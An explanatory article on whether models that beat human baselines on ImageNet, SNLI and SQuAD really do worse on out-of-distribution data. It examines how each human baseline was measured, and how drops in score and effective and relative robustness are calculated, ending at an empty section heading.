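# Models that beat human benchmark scores but do worse on out-of-distribution data: the evidence from ImageNet, SNLI and SQuAD

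## The three benchmarks and the claim made about them

A machine learning benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers and a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. A model is a program that learns a task from examples. Its makers train it on a training set and then score it on a separate test set. In ImageNet, the model names the object in a photograph. In SNLI, it judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in SQuAD, it finds the answer to a question in a passage of text.

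Researchers have reported models that score above the human baseline on ImageNet, SNLI and SQuAD. The human baseline is the score people got under some stated procedure. Other researchers have tested models on different data for the same tasks and reported much lower scores. Many writers conclude from these findings that the models learned the benchmark rather than the task. How far that conclusion holds depends a good deal on how the benchmarks were built and what the scores measure.

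### ImageNet

The full ImageNet collection has about 14 million photographs under some 22,000 concepts from WordNet, a database of English that groups synonyms together. The benchmark usually called ImageNet is smaller, and comes from the classification task of a yearly competition that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the benchmark was built. A model receives a photograph and has to name the object in it from a list of 1,000 categories. These are more specific than the words people use in everyday speech, and 120 of them are breeds of dog.

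The team searched for photographs on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and other search engines, using the name of each category and its synonyms. They added words from broader concepts ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then looked at the photographs next to a definition of the category and marked the ones that contained the object. Several workers voted on each photograph, and a hard category such as "Burmese cat" could need more votes than an easier one such as "cat". Since 2012 the benchmark has had 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images.

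The workers judged only whether a photograph contained the object in the query, so each photograph has a single label however many objects it shows. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a photograph labelled "strawberry" that contains both a strawberry and an apple. A model that answers "apple" has correctly named an object in the photograph, but its answer doesn't match the label.

Their remedy was to let a model give five answers per image. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which any of the five matches the label, while top-1 accuracy counts only the answer in which the model has the highest confidence. If a model ranks "apple" first and "strawberry" second, the image is an error under top-1 and a success under top-5. The gap between the two can be wide. The best ImageNet model that Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*,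 tested scored 83% top-1 and 96% top-5 on the same images, so a comparison between people and models means little until one knows which metric it uses. (Multi-label accuracy, a later alternative, accepts any label that reviewers judged correct.)

### SNLI

The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) corpus consists of 570,152 pairs of English sentences, each a premise followed by a hypothesis. A model has to classify each pair by whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). For example, the corpus pairs the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" with the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport", and all five people who judged this pair chose entailment.

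Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, took nearly all their premises from Flickr30k, a collection of photograph captions. They chose captions because having both sentences describe the same photograph removes most of the doubt about whether they describe the same event. This matters because a sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific contradicts one about a boat sinking in the Atlantic only if both describe the same event.

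About 2,500 Mechanical Turk workers wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw a caption without its photograph and wrote three new captions: one that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". This procedure balances the three labels, so a model that guesses gets about a third of the items right. Workers also knew the label before they wrote the sentence, and later studies found clues to the label in the wording.

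The metric is accuracy against a "gold" label. For about a tenth of the pairs, including the whole development and test sets of 10,000 pairs each, four more workers labelled each pair, and the label chosen by at least three of the five people became the gold one. About 2% of these pairs had no such majority, and researchers leave them out of the scoring. All five people agreed on 58% of the pairs, and an individual judgement matched the gold label 89% of the time.

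### SQuAD

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset, SQuAD, has 107,785 questions on paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. The answer to each question is a span, a continuous stretch of words in the paragraph. For example, one paragraph explains that precipitation is water vapour that condenses in the atmosphere and falls under gravity, and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity".

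Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built *SQuAD* from Wikipedia articles, drawn at random from the 10,000 that ranked highest by a measure of how other Wikipedia pages link to them. Crowdworkers read a paragraph, wrote up to five questions about it and highlighted the answers. They were encouraged to use their own words, and the interface blocked copying from the text. Other workers supplied at least two more answers to each development and test question, because people often mark slightly different spans for the same answer.

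Exact match is the share of questions on which the model's span is identical to one of the human answers, apart from punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". The F1 score gives partial credit for shared words. Rajpurkar and colleagues mention a case in which the spans "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough" compete, and it serves well for a calculation. Let the longer one be the reference answer and the shorter one the model's. Without "the", the reference has four words and the model's answer has two, and both of those are in the reference:

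- precision (the share of the model's words that are in the reference) = 2/2 = 1
- recall (the share of the reference's words that the model gave) = 2/4 = 0.5
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67

The same answer gets 0 for exact match. If a question has several reference answers, the highest F1 counts. The benchmark score is the average over all questions, and papers usually report it on a scale of 0 to 100. SQuAD 2.0, released in 2018, adds questions that the passage does not answer.

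### Test items from the same source and from elsewhere

A benchmark score is of interest for what it predicts about items outside the benchmark. Recht and colleagues set out the usual reasoning. Suppose the items of a task come from a distribution D, meaning a pool in which each sort of item turns up with a fixed frequency. Nobody can score a model on the whole of D, so researchers draw a test set S from it and use the error on S,

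error on S = (items in S that the model gets wrong) / (all items in S),

as an estimate of the error on D. The estimate is a good one if S is large and had no influence on the model. With 10,000 items, chance in the drawing shifts the accuracy by at most about one point in either direction at 95% confidence. But the reasoning reaches only as far as D.

All three benchmarks roughly follow this scheme, so their test items are in-distribution data. The ImageNet team gathered the validation and test images by the same procedure as the training images and divided them at random. Rajpurkar and colleagues split SQuAD's articles at random, with 80% for training and 10% each for development and test. All the SNLI pairs came from one crowdsourcing procedure, and no Flickr30k caption appears in more than one part of the dataset.

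Because the training and test items were collected in the same way, any regularity introduced by the collection process appears in both. If SNLI's workers tended to write false captions in a certain style, a model could learn the style and do well on the test without using the premise. A feature that predicts the right answer in the benchmark but not in the task more generally is called a shortcut, and an in-distribution test can't reveal that a model relies on one.

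Hence the interest in new data, which come in three kinds.

A replication test set is an attempt to draw from D again by repeating the original procedure as closely as possible. Recht and colleagues made one for ImageNet, called ImageNetV2, with 10,000 images. They searched Flickr for photographs uploaded in about the same period as the originals and gave Mechanical Turk workers the original instructions. They still found it "astonishingly hard" to match the original distribution, so how close each replication came is an open question.

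A natural shift takes items from a different source without altering them. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) used the SQuAD procedure to build test sets from New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. They kept the interface, the instructions and the typical passage length the same, so that mainly the source of the text varied. They also built a new Wikipedia test set to replicate the original and serve as a control for the other three.

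In a constructed shift, someone edits, distorts or writes items to test a model. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a misleading sentence to the end of SQuAD paragraphs. One paragraph reports that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38, and the question is which quarterback was 38 in that game. They added that a quarterback named Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". This does not change the correct answer, but BiDAF, one of the models they tested, switched from Elway to Dean.

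It would be a mistake to pool results from these kinds of data. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions and found that resistance to edited images carried over little, if at all, to unedited images from new sources. (They count ImageNetV2 among the natural shifts, since its photographs are unmodified.)

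Adversarial filtering, which means keeping only the items that chosen models get wrong, can be part of a natural or a constructed shift. ImageNet-A, for instance, consists of real photographs that a standard model, ResNet-50, misclassified, so that model scores low on them by design. Bowman (2021) points out in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that as long as a model makes any errors at all, one can assemble a test set on which it scores zero, and models that closely resemble it will do badly there too. The size of a drop on filtered data is therefore not very informative on its own.

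### The claim as an argument

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, state the claim for all three benchmarks at once. Neural networks, they write, have reached "superhuman performance" on ImageNet, SNLI and SQuAD, while their performance "degrades considerably" on out-of-distribution or adversarial samples. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced the image model CLIP, has a version for ImageNet alone, in which models on new test sets often fall well below both their own ImageNet accuracy and human accuracy. With the steps written out, the argument runs:

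1. Models score above humans on the benchmark.
2. The same models score much lower on other data for the same task.
3. Humans do not drop comparably on those data.
4. So the benchmark score overstates the models' ability at the task.

A study supports the claim only if it scored the same models on both sets of data, those models had beaten the human score on the original data, and someone measured humans on the new data. The models must be the same because a weak model's failure is no evidence about a strong one. Writers often leave out the human measurement, but the argument fails without it. If people lose as many points as the models do, the simplest explanation is that the new items are harder or that their labels are worse.

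Jia and Liang's paper is one of two that Le Bras and colleagues cite as evidence of the degradation. Jia and Liang tested both models and crowdworkers on the original and altered paragraphs, and the models' scores fell far more. But no model had yet passed the human score of 91.2 F1, and the best published system in 2017 scored 84.7. The paper is good evidence that the models of its day were brittle, but it cannot by itself show that models with superhuman scores are brittle.

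Bowman, who was also the first author of the SNLI paper, criticises this use of the 2017 study. He notes that the study's strongest system fell from 81 to 39 F1 on the altered paragraphs, while XLNet-Base, a model from 2019, fell from 89 to 69, which is still a large drop but about half the size. He also drew a random sample of ten papers that analysed pretrained language models at a 2021 conference. None of them studied a model newer than summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, which dates from 2018. Readers of such papers will tend to compare the successes of the newest models with the failures of older ones and see a contradiction, when the analysis may only be lagging behind the models.

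Whether a model has passed the human score can also depend on which people set it. Miller and colleagues tested more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on both the old and the new data. The best models scored well above the crowdworkers' original score but only level with the paper's own authors, who had practised on 500 examples before answering about 1,000 questions from each test set.

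Testing people on the new data checks both the people and the data. Many disagreements between annotators reflect differences in judgement rather than mistakes, and Bowman points out that one could in principle filter a test set until a careful person scored 0% on it. Sometimes different teams measure human accuracy and model accuracy. For ImageNetV2, Taori and colleagues cite a separate experiment in which people classified the new images about as accurately as the old ones.

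## What "better than humans" has meant on each benchmark

The first step of the argument is that models score above humans on the benchmark. For ImageNet, the human score comes from one person who trained for the task, and for SNLI and SQuAD it comes from crowdworkers. The table gives the human baselines and the first models known to have passed them. (An ensemble is a group of models that produce one answer together.)

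| Benchmark | Human baseline | Where it comes from | First model above it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5.1% top-5 error | One annotator with practice, on 1,500 test images | Ensemble of six networks from Microsoft Research, 4.94% | 2015 |
| SNLI | 89.0% agreement with the gold label | Individual crowdworkers, against a majority vote that included their own | Uncertain; BERT had 90.8% by August 2019 | Between September 2017 and August 2019 |
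| SQuAD 1.1, exact match | 82.3 | One crowdworker's answer per question, against other workers' answers | r-net+ (ensemble), Microsoft Research Asia, 82.7 | 3 January 2018 |
| SQuAD 1.1, F1 | 91.2 | The same | nlnet (ensemble), Microsoft Research Asia, 91.7 | 26 September 2018 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 86.83 exact match, 89.45 F1 | Figures that the dataset's makers published in 2018 | BERT + DAE + AoA (ensemble), HIT and iFLYTEK, 87.15 and 89.47 | 20 March 2019 |

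Models have also passed the human average on two collections of language tasks, GLUE and its harder successor, SuperGLUE. For GLUE, Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, gave non-experts brief instructions and 20 examples per task. These people beat the best model of May 2019, which averaged 83.9, but models passed the human average soon afterwards. By early 2021, models had passed it on SuperGLUE too.

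### ImageNet: one trained annotator

Russakovsky and colleagues compared people with GoogLeNet, the model that won the 2014 competition. They found the task extremely hard for untrained people, mostly because they didn't know the right category was on the list. So the researchers built a web page that showed a test image beside all 1,000 categories. Related categories were grouped together, each with 13 training photographs, and the annotator could search by name before choosing five.

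The first annotator practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 from the test set, at an average of about one a minute, though some dog breeds took several minutes. This person had a top-5 error rate of 5.1%, against 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same images, so in 2014 the human was still ahead. If the two were equally accurate, chance would give the person a lead this large only about 2% of the time (p = 0.022).

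The second annotator practised on only 100 images, then labelled 258 with an error rate of 12.0%, about twice GoogLeNet's 5.8% on the same images. In nearly half of the errors, the annotator had failed to notice that the right category was an option. If this had been the only annotator in the experiment, GoogLeNet would have been reported as better than humans.

A higher human baseline combines the two annotators' results on the 204 images they both labelled. Both were right on 174 images, only the first on 19, only the second on 6, and neither on 5. If an image counts as correct whenever at least one of them was right, the error rate is 5/204, or about 2.4%, compared with 4.9% for GoogLeNet. Russakovsky and colleagues call this an "optimistic" human. The measure favours the humans, because two people with five guesses each can name up to ten categories, while the model names five. Still,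 the two annotators mostly failed on different images, so a pair who worked together would probably do better than either alone.

The team then went through the errors on the 1,500 images by hand. The main types, as shares of each side's errors, were:

| Type of error | First annotator | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing similar species or breeds | 37% | 7% |
| Not knowing that the category was an option | 24% | does not apply |
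| Several objects in the image | 16% | 24% |
| Too few example photographs of the category | 5% | does not apply |
| Very small or thin object | 0% | 21% |
| Photo filter that distorts colour or contrast | 0% | 13% |
| Drawing, toy, statue or other abstract form | 0% | 6% |

So more than half of the person's errors came from not knowing a species or not knowing the list of labels. Someone who mistakes one terrier for another has still recognized a dog. GoogLeNet's typical errors were ones that people almost never made, such as missing an ant on a stem or sunglasses on a face. Similar error rates can come from very different errors, and a benchmark with 120 breeds of dog gives a lot of weight to knowledge that most people lack.

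A year later, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) claimed to have passed the human baseline. Its ensemble of six networks had a top-5 error rate of 4.94% on the full test set of 100,000 images. Its best single network had an error rate of 5.71% on the validation images, better than any earlier ensemble but worse than the human annotator.

The margin over the annotator was 0.16 points, or two to three images in 1,500. That is well within the uncertainty of the human figure. For an error rate of 5.1% on a random sample of 1,500 images,

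standard error = √(0.051 × 0.949 / 1,500) ≈ 0.0057,

so with 95% confidence the annotator's error rate on the whole test set would lie between about 4.0% and 6.2%. What the 2015 result supports is that an ensemble had drawn level with one well-practised person. (Another team tested five people in 2020, on the original photographs and on newly collected ones.)

He and colleagues warned that their result does not mean that "machine vision outperforms human vision on object recognition in general". Their model could name a coucal and a komondor, where most people would only say "bird" and "dog". But it missed 49% of the letter openers and 38% of the spotlights, and they noted that machines still made obvious errors on everyday categories, in cases that are trivial for people.

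### SNLI: agreement with a vote

The human figure for SNLI, 89.0%, is the share of individual labels that match the gold label, and it comes from the labelling process itself. Bowman and colleagues caught some workers guessing at random in an early batch and then restricted the labelling to about 30 trusted workers, so the figure mostly reflects careful annotators. But each annotator's label also helped decide the gold label, while a model's predictions did not, so the 89.0% is hard to compare with a model's score.

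Take a pair with three votes for entailment and two for neutral. The gold label is entailment, and the three people who chose it count as correct. Without any one of them the pair would have had no gold label, because the rule requires three matching votes. The published percentages allow a rough estimate of how often this happened. All five people agreed on 58.3% of the pairs and 2.0% had no majority, which leaves 39.7% with a majority of four or three. Let *x* be the percentage of pairs with four matching votes and *y* the percentage with three. If the 89.0% is an average over the pairs that have a gold label, then

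*x* + *y* = 39.7

5 × 58.3 + 4*x* + 3*y* = 5 × 0.89 × 98.0

and so *x* ≈ 25.5 and *y* ≈ 14.2. On that reading, about 9% of all labels on these pairs matched the gold label only because the person's own vote had completed the majority. (If the average also covers the pairs without a gold label, *y* is about 5 and the share is about 3%.) A person who came to the test from outside, as a model does, would probably have scored somewhat below 89.0%. Bowman and colleagues also report how often a label matched the one that the author of the sentence had intended, and this figure is lower, at 85.8%.

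The comparison favours people in the ways described so far, but it also favours models on pairs where people disagree about the label. *Soft Label Memorization-Generalization for Natural Language Inference* (Lalor, Wu and Yu, 2017) used 180 SNLI training pairs, each with labels from 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers. In one pair, a boy laughs as he reaches for a balloon, and the hypothesis is "The boy plays with the balloon." The gold label is entailment, which about 66% of the workers chose. Another 32% chose neutral, which is also sensible, since the boy may only be taking hold of the balloon.

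A worker picked at random from this crowd has a 66% chance of matching the gold label on the balloon pair, while a model that has learned to predict the most common answer will match it every time. On items like this, a model can outscore the workers whose labels it was trained on without understanding the sentences any better than they do. Passing the human baseline on SNLI therefore means, at least in part, predicting the majority label more accurately than a single worker does.

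For some pairs, even the majority label depends partly on which workers are asked. Another of the 180 has the premise that a man and a woman are walking away from a crowded street fair, and the hypothesis that a group of men are walking together. Lalor and colleagues give its gold label as contradiction, which 54% of the workers chose, against 41% for neutral. Five workers drawn at random from such a crowd would give contradiction at least three votes about 58% of the time, and neutral about 34% of the time. Otherwise, there would be no gold label. Agreement was also lower for neutral than for contradiction across the whole corpus. Bowman and colleagues measured a Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, of 0.60 for neutral and 0.77 for contradiction.

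The date when models passed the annotators' agreement of 89.0% is less certain than the ImageNet date. In September 2017, Gong, Luo and Zhang's *Natural Language Inference over Interaction Space* compared 20 published results, the best of which was their own ensemble's 88.9%. In August 2019, *StructBERT* reported 91.7% for a variant of BERT, 0.9 points above BERT, which puts BERT at 90.8%. On a test set of 9,824 pairs, sampling error is only about half a point in either direction, so the variant's 2.7-point lead over the annotators' agreement is statistically significant. It is less clear what that lead measures, given how the gold labels were produced.

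### SQuAD: two metrics and two versions

SQuAD has two published human scores for what looks like the same test. Rajpurkar and colleagues' paper reported 77.0 exact match and 86.8 F1, while Stanford's leaderboard lists 82.3 and 91.2.

For the SQuAD paper, the researchers measured human performance by treating the second worker answer to each question as the human's and scoring it against the others. They asked the workers who supplied the extra answers to mark the shortest span that answered the question, recommended a pace of five questions in two minutes, and paid them $9 an hour.

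The figures in the paper are for SQuAD 1.0, and those on the leaderboard are for SQuAD 1.1. The questions probably hadn't become easier, because Rajpurkar and colleagues mention a model that scored 70.3 F1 on version 1.1 and about the same on version 1.0. A change in the human answers or the reference answers is a more likely explanation for the difference in human scores, which are sensitive to such things. Even within version 1.0, the human score was 86.8 F1 on the test questions and 90.5 on the development questions, although the researchers had divided the articles at random.

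The procedure also puts the human at a small disadvantage, because the human answer is compared with one fewer reference than the model's. Suppose the three answers to a question are "monsoon trough", "movement of the monsoon trough" and "monsoon trough". The second is treated as the human's answer and scored against the other two, so it gets 0 for exact match. A model that gives the same answer gets full marks if it is scored against all three.

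Rajpurkar and colleagues found that most human "errors" on SQuAD were disagreements about where an answer begins and ends, with few fundamental disagreements about what the answer was. On the development questions, the human F1 was 95.4 when the answer was a person and 82.4 when it was a verb phrase, where it is often unclear how many words belong to the answer. The team also checked 192 questions and judged 6.1% ambiguous, meaning that they disagreed with the crowdworkers' answer or that the question had no single answer.

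This may be why models passed the two human scores at different times. On 3 January 2018 r-net+, an ensemble from Microsoft Research Asia, reached 82.7 exact match, just above the human 82.3. Alibaba's SLQA+ followed two days later. But r-net+'s F1 was 88.5, nearly three points below the human 91.2, and no model passed the human F1 until nlnet did on 26 September, almost nine months later. Exact match rewards reproducing the workers' habits about span length. A model can learn these habits from the tens of thousands of answers in the training set, while a worker who has only read the instructions has much less to learn them from. F1 gives partial credit when the boundaries differ, so it better measures whether a model or person found the right part of the text.

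The date when models passed humans also depends on which human score is used. Measured against the scores in the paper, the leaderboard models would have passed humans on exact match in July 2017 and on F1 in November 2017. That comparison isn't fair because it mixes the two versions of the dataset, and a reader who relies on the paper's human F1 score of 86.8 will date the F1 result ten months too early.

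SQuAD 2.0 shows how narrow the achievement of 2018 was. It includes more than 50,000 unanswerable questions that crowdworkers wrote to resemble answerable ones, and a model has to recognise them and decline to answer. In the autumn of 2018, Google's single-model entry for BERT scored 91.8 F1 on version 1.1, a little above the human baseline. Its entry for version 2.0 scored 83.1, more than six points below the human 89.5. The passages and the span format don't explain that difference. Every question in version 1.1 has an answer, so a model could beat the human baseline there without being able to tell when a question has none.

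On 20 March 2019, an ensemble from a joint laboratory of HIT and iFLYTEK passed the human scores for both exact match and F1 on SQuAD 2.0, but its lead in F1 was only 0.02 points. By June 2021, the best entry was ahead of the human scores by 4.1 points in exact match and 3.8 in F1.

### Whether the comparison is fair

After the results of January 2018, CNN and others reported that computers now read better than people. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, objects in *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* that SQuAD is not a contest between machines and top human readers, as chess matches have been. It says the human score does not measure how well people can do on the test, and is there to help find vague or poorly defined questions. Full Fact is right that the score does not measure how well people can do, but finding such questions was not its only purpose. Rajpurkar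 and colleagues say they collected the extra answers partly "to get an indication of human performance".

However, a score from workers at 24 seconds per question falls well short of measuring the limit of human performance. With practice, Miller and colleagues themselves matched the best models. Nangia and Bowman acknowledged this limitation for GLUE, calling their own figure a conservative estimate. Such a figure is a lower bound on human performance, so a model that scores below it clearly has room to improve, as models did in May 2019. When a model scores above it, we learn that the model beats people with a few minutes of training, but how it compares with people who try hard is still unknown.

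The ImageNet annotator had practised on 500 images and could see 13 photographs per category, while the networks had trained on about 1.2 million labelled images. People bring a lifetime of seeing and reading to these tasks, but they are less familiar with a benchmark's conventions, such as which 1,000 category names are allowed or how long an answer span should be. A model can therefore outscore people because it has learned these conventions, rather than because it is better at the task.

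The baselines were still useful for Nangia and Bowman's purpose, which was to find out how much room for progress a benchmark has left. When a model agrees with the labels more often than the annotators do, further gains may consist largely of fitting the labellers' quirks, and a new test is needed. Some baselines were also hard to beat. Very few people would spend 25 hours sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, and an ordinary person would have an error rate much higher than 5.1%, as the second annotator did after less practice.

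The first models to pass the human scores did so by doubtfully narrow margins, but some of those margins have since grown. On SQuAD 1.1, the best entry of July 2021 had 90.6 exact match and 95.7 F1, which is 8.3 and 4.5 points above the human figures on the leaderboard. Using the second answer as the human prediction can't plausibly explain a gap that large, so it is safe to say that models outscore the crowdworkers on SQuAD, though not necessarily careful readers.

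A flawed human baseline matters less to the argument about out-of-distribution data if the same kind of people take both tests under the same rules. Suppose haste lowers crowdworkers' scores by five points on both the original and the new items. Their absolute scores are then too low, but the difference between the two is unaffected, and the argument compares that difference with the models' drop. The comparison becomes unreliable when a hurried crowdworker sets the score on one dataset and a patient researcher sets it on the other.

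## How a drop in score is measured

A drop is the original score minus the score on the new data. It can have more than one cause, and it can seem alarming or mild depending on how a writer converts the two scores into a percentage.

### Three parts of a drop

Recht and colleagues split the difference between two test scores into three parts. As before, S is the original test set and D is the distribution it came from. S′ is the new test set and D′ is the distribution behind it. With L for the model's error on each of these,

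L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

The middle quantities cancel, so the equation always holds. Since L is an error and not an accuracy, a model that does worse on the new data makes the left side negative. The parts are:

- **Adaptivity gap (L_S − L_D).** Researchers try many versions of a model on the same test set and keep the best. Some of those versions suit these particular items by luck, so the error on S comes out lower than the error on D. This is adaptive overfitting.
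- **Distribution gap (L_D − L_D′).** The new items may differ systematically from the old ones, for instance because they are harder.
- **Generalization gap (L_D′ − L_S′).** The new test set is a sample, and chance may have made it harder or easier than D′ as a whole.

Only L_S and L_S′ can be observed. Chance is the easiest part of the drop to rule out, because it rarely shifts accuracy by more than a point on a test set of 10,000 images, and Recht and colleagues found drops of 11 to 14 points on their new ImageNet images.

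A single model's two scores are not enough to tell whether the drop comes from adaptive overfitting or a change in distribution. Comparing models from different years can help separate the two, because later models come after more years of tuning on the same test set. If tuning caused the drop, later models should have more inflated scores, and their gains on the old images should shrink or vanish on the new ones. Recht and colleagues instead found that, across models spanning about a decade, each extra point on the old images went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones (95% interval 1.07 to 1.19), and the ranking of the models hardly changed. They concluded that most of the drop comes from the change in distribution.

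The comparison can't detect overfitting that lowers every model's score by the same number of points. Ruling that out would require a second test set drawn from exactly the same pool as the first and kept hidden for years. Recht and colleagues knew of no such test set for ImageNet.

### One drop, several percentages

PNASNet, the best model on the original images in their study, had a top-1 accuracy of 82.9% there and 72.2% on the new ones. Its errors therefore rose from 17.1% to 27.8% of the images. This gives three figures:

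- drop = 82.9 − 72.2 = 10.7 points
- relative drop = 10.7 / 82.9 ≈ 13% of the original accuracy
- growth in errors = 10.7 / 17.1 ≈ 63% more errors

All three describe the same result. They can also rank models in opposite orders, as the scores of four well-known networks show:

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Relative drop | Growth in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
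| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 22% | 29% |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 17% | 48% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 14% | 52% |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 13% | 63% |

AlexNet had the largest drop and PNASNet the smallest, whether measured in points or relative to the original score. The order reverses when the drop is measured by growth in errors, because a strong model starts with few errors and even a modest number of new ones is a large proportional increase.

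A phrase such as "a 40% drop" is ambiguous. Starting from 80% accuracy, it could mean a fall to 40% (40 points), to 48% (40% of the original accuracy) or to 72% (40% more errors). How large a drop looks also depends on whether accuracy or errors are compared. PNASNet's top-5 accuracy fell from about 96% to 90%, a drop of six points that more than doubled its errors.

None of these figures tells us whether 10.7 points is a lot for a model of this strength. For that, Recht and colleagues' fitted line is useful:

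new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

For PNASNet, the line predicts a new accuracy of 1.11 × 82.9 − 20.2 ≈ 71.8, and the model scored 72.2, about 0.4 points higher. The 95% interval for its new accuracy runs from 71.3 to 73.1, so the extra 0.4 could easily be chance. PNASNet's accuracy therefore fell about as much as expected for a model with its original score.

### Effective and relative robustness

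Taori and colleagues turned this comparison with a trend into a measure. They imagine one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second scores higher on the new data, but it lost 14 points where the first lost 5, and its higher score there may owe more to its better start than to any resistance to the change. Let acc₁ be a model's accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ its accuracy on the new data, and β(x) the new accuracy that the trend predicts for a standard accuracy of x. The effective robustness of a model *f* is

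ρ(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − β(acc₁(*f*))

A model on the trend has an effective robustness of zero, however far it dropped.

To find β, Taori and colleagues fitted a straight line to 78 standard models, which were trained on the usual ImageNet training set with no special measure to make them robust. They plotted each accuracy *p* as its logit, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds of a right answer. Each step of 1 on this scale multiplies the odds by the same amount, so three steps up from 50% lead to 73%, 88% and 95%. Accuracy cannot pass 100%, and a line fitted to plain percentages tends to be inaccurate over a wide range. For example, Recht and colleagues' line predicts 18.8% for Fisher vectors, a method older than the neural networks in their study, but the actual score was 24.1%.

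After rescaling, the newer PNASNet shows a larger drop than AlexNet. PNASNet had 4.8 right answers for every wrong one on the old images and 2.6 on the new, so its odds fell by 46%, while AlexNet's fell by 40%. PNASNet's smaller drop in percentage points is therefore not evidence that it is more robust. These figures also slightly weaken the case against adaptive overfitting. If PNASNet's odds had fallen by only 40%, it would have scored about 74.6% on the new images, so an increase in overfitting from AlexNet to PNASNet could explain roughly two of the 10.7 points PNASNet lost, but hardly the rest.

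*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) points out that making a model less accurate can raise its effective robustness. Suppose PNASNet answered at random on half of the images. Its accuracy would be about 41.5% on the original images and 36.2% on the new ones. Other models that score 41.5% on the original images should score about 29% on the new ones, if their odds fall by about as much as those of the four networks. The altered PNASNet would therefore have an effective robustness of about 7 points, even though it would be less accurate than the unaltered model on both sets of images.

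Taori and colleagues guard against this with a companion measure. If *f*′ is a model with some change meant to make it robust, and *f* is the same model without the change, the relative robustness of *f*′ is

τ(*f*′) = acc₂(*f*′) − acc₂(*f*)

For the spoiled PNASNet this is 36.2 − 72.2 = −36 points. A useful change should make both measures positive.

Both measures compare models only with other models. A person who scored 83% on both the old and the new images would be about 11 points above the models' trend, so a model can have an effective robustness of zero and still score well below that person on the new images.

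### Whether resistance to distortions carries over

The testbed of 204 models in 213 conditions was designed to use these two measures. Besides standard models, it includes 86 models with some change meant to make them more robust, such as training on distorted images, and 30 trained on much more data than the ImageNet training set. The conditions include seven natural shifts, 38 kinds of distortion (such as noise, blur and simulated fog), and adversarial attacks, which are small changes to the pixels computed to mislead a model.

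Many researchers had used distortions as a stand-in for natural shifts, which are harder to collect. Taori and colleagues checked whether models with high effective robustness to distortions also had it on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none, so robustness to distortions accounts for about 6% (0.24 squared) of the variation in robustness on ImageNetV2. For adversarial attacks the correlation was −0.05. Some single distortions, such as changes in brightness, were better predictors than the average over all distortions, but models trained on them still gained little on new datasets.

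More training data helped somewhat. On ImageNetV2, a model trained on 300 million additional images dropped 7.5 points, less than the 8.6 the trend predicted. Another model trained on the same collection did slightly worse than the trend predicted, so the amount of data alone doesn't explain the gain.

The need for relative robustness was clearest on video. One test scored each model on the frame it handled worst among neighbouring frames that look nearly the same to people. Models trained to withstand adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on this test. But the variants of one common network, ResNet-50, had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, so the unmodified network still got more of the difficult frames right. On a second video dataset, Taori and colleagues report positive values on both measures for a ResNet-50 trained on heavily compressed images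 (5.4 effective, 6.3 relative), but these gains did not appear consistently on the other natural shifts.

The trend can also bend. ImageNet-A consists of photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. Models weaker than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, while among stronger models each extra point on ImageNet comes with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues had to fit separate lines on either side of this bend, which results largely from how the photographs were selected.

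A reader also has to check how a paper defines "effective robustness". *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) defines it as the new accuracy divided by the original, which would be 0.87 for PNASNet. Ponnock trained small image models to copy a teacher network's attention maps, which record the parts of an image the network draws on. As these models trained longer, their robustness rose when measured as a ratio but fell when measured as distance from the trend. Ponnock reports both results and warns that the two definitions can give conflicting results when models differ in original accuracy.

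### Why a steady trend can go with a large drop

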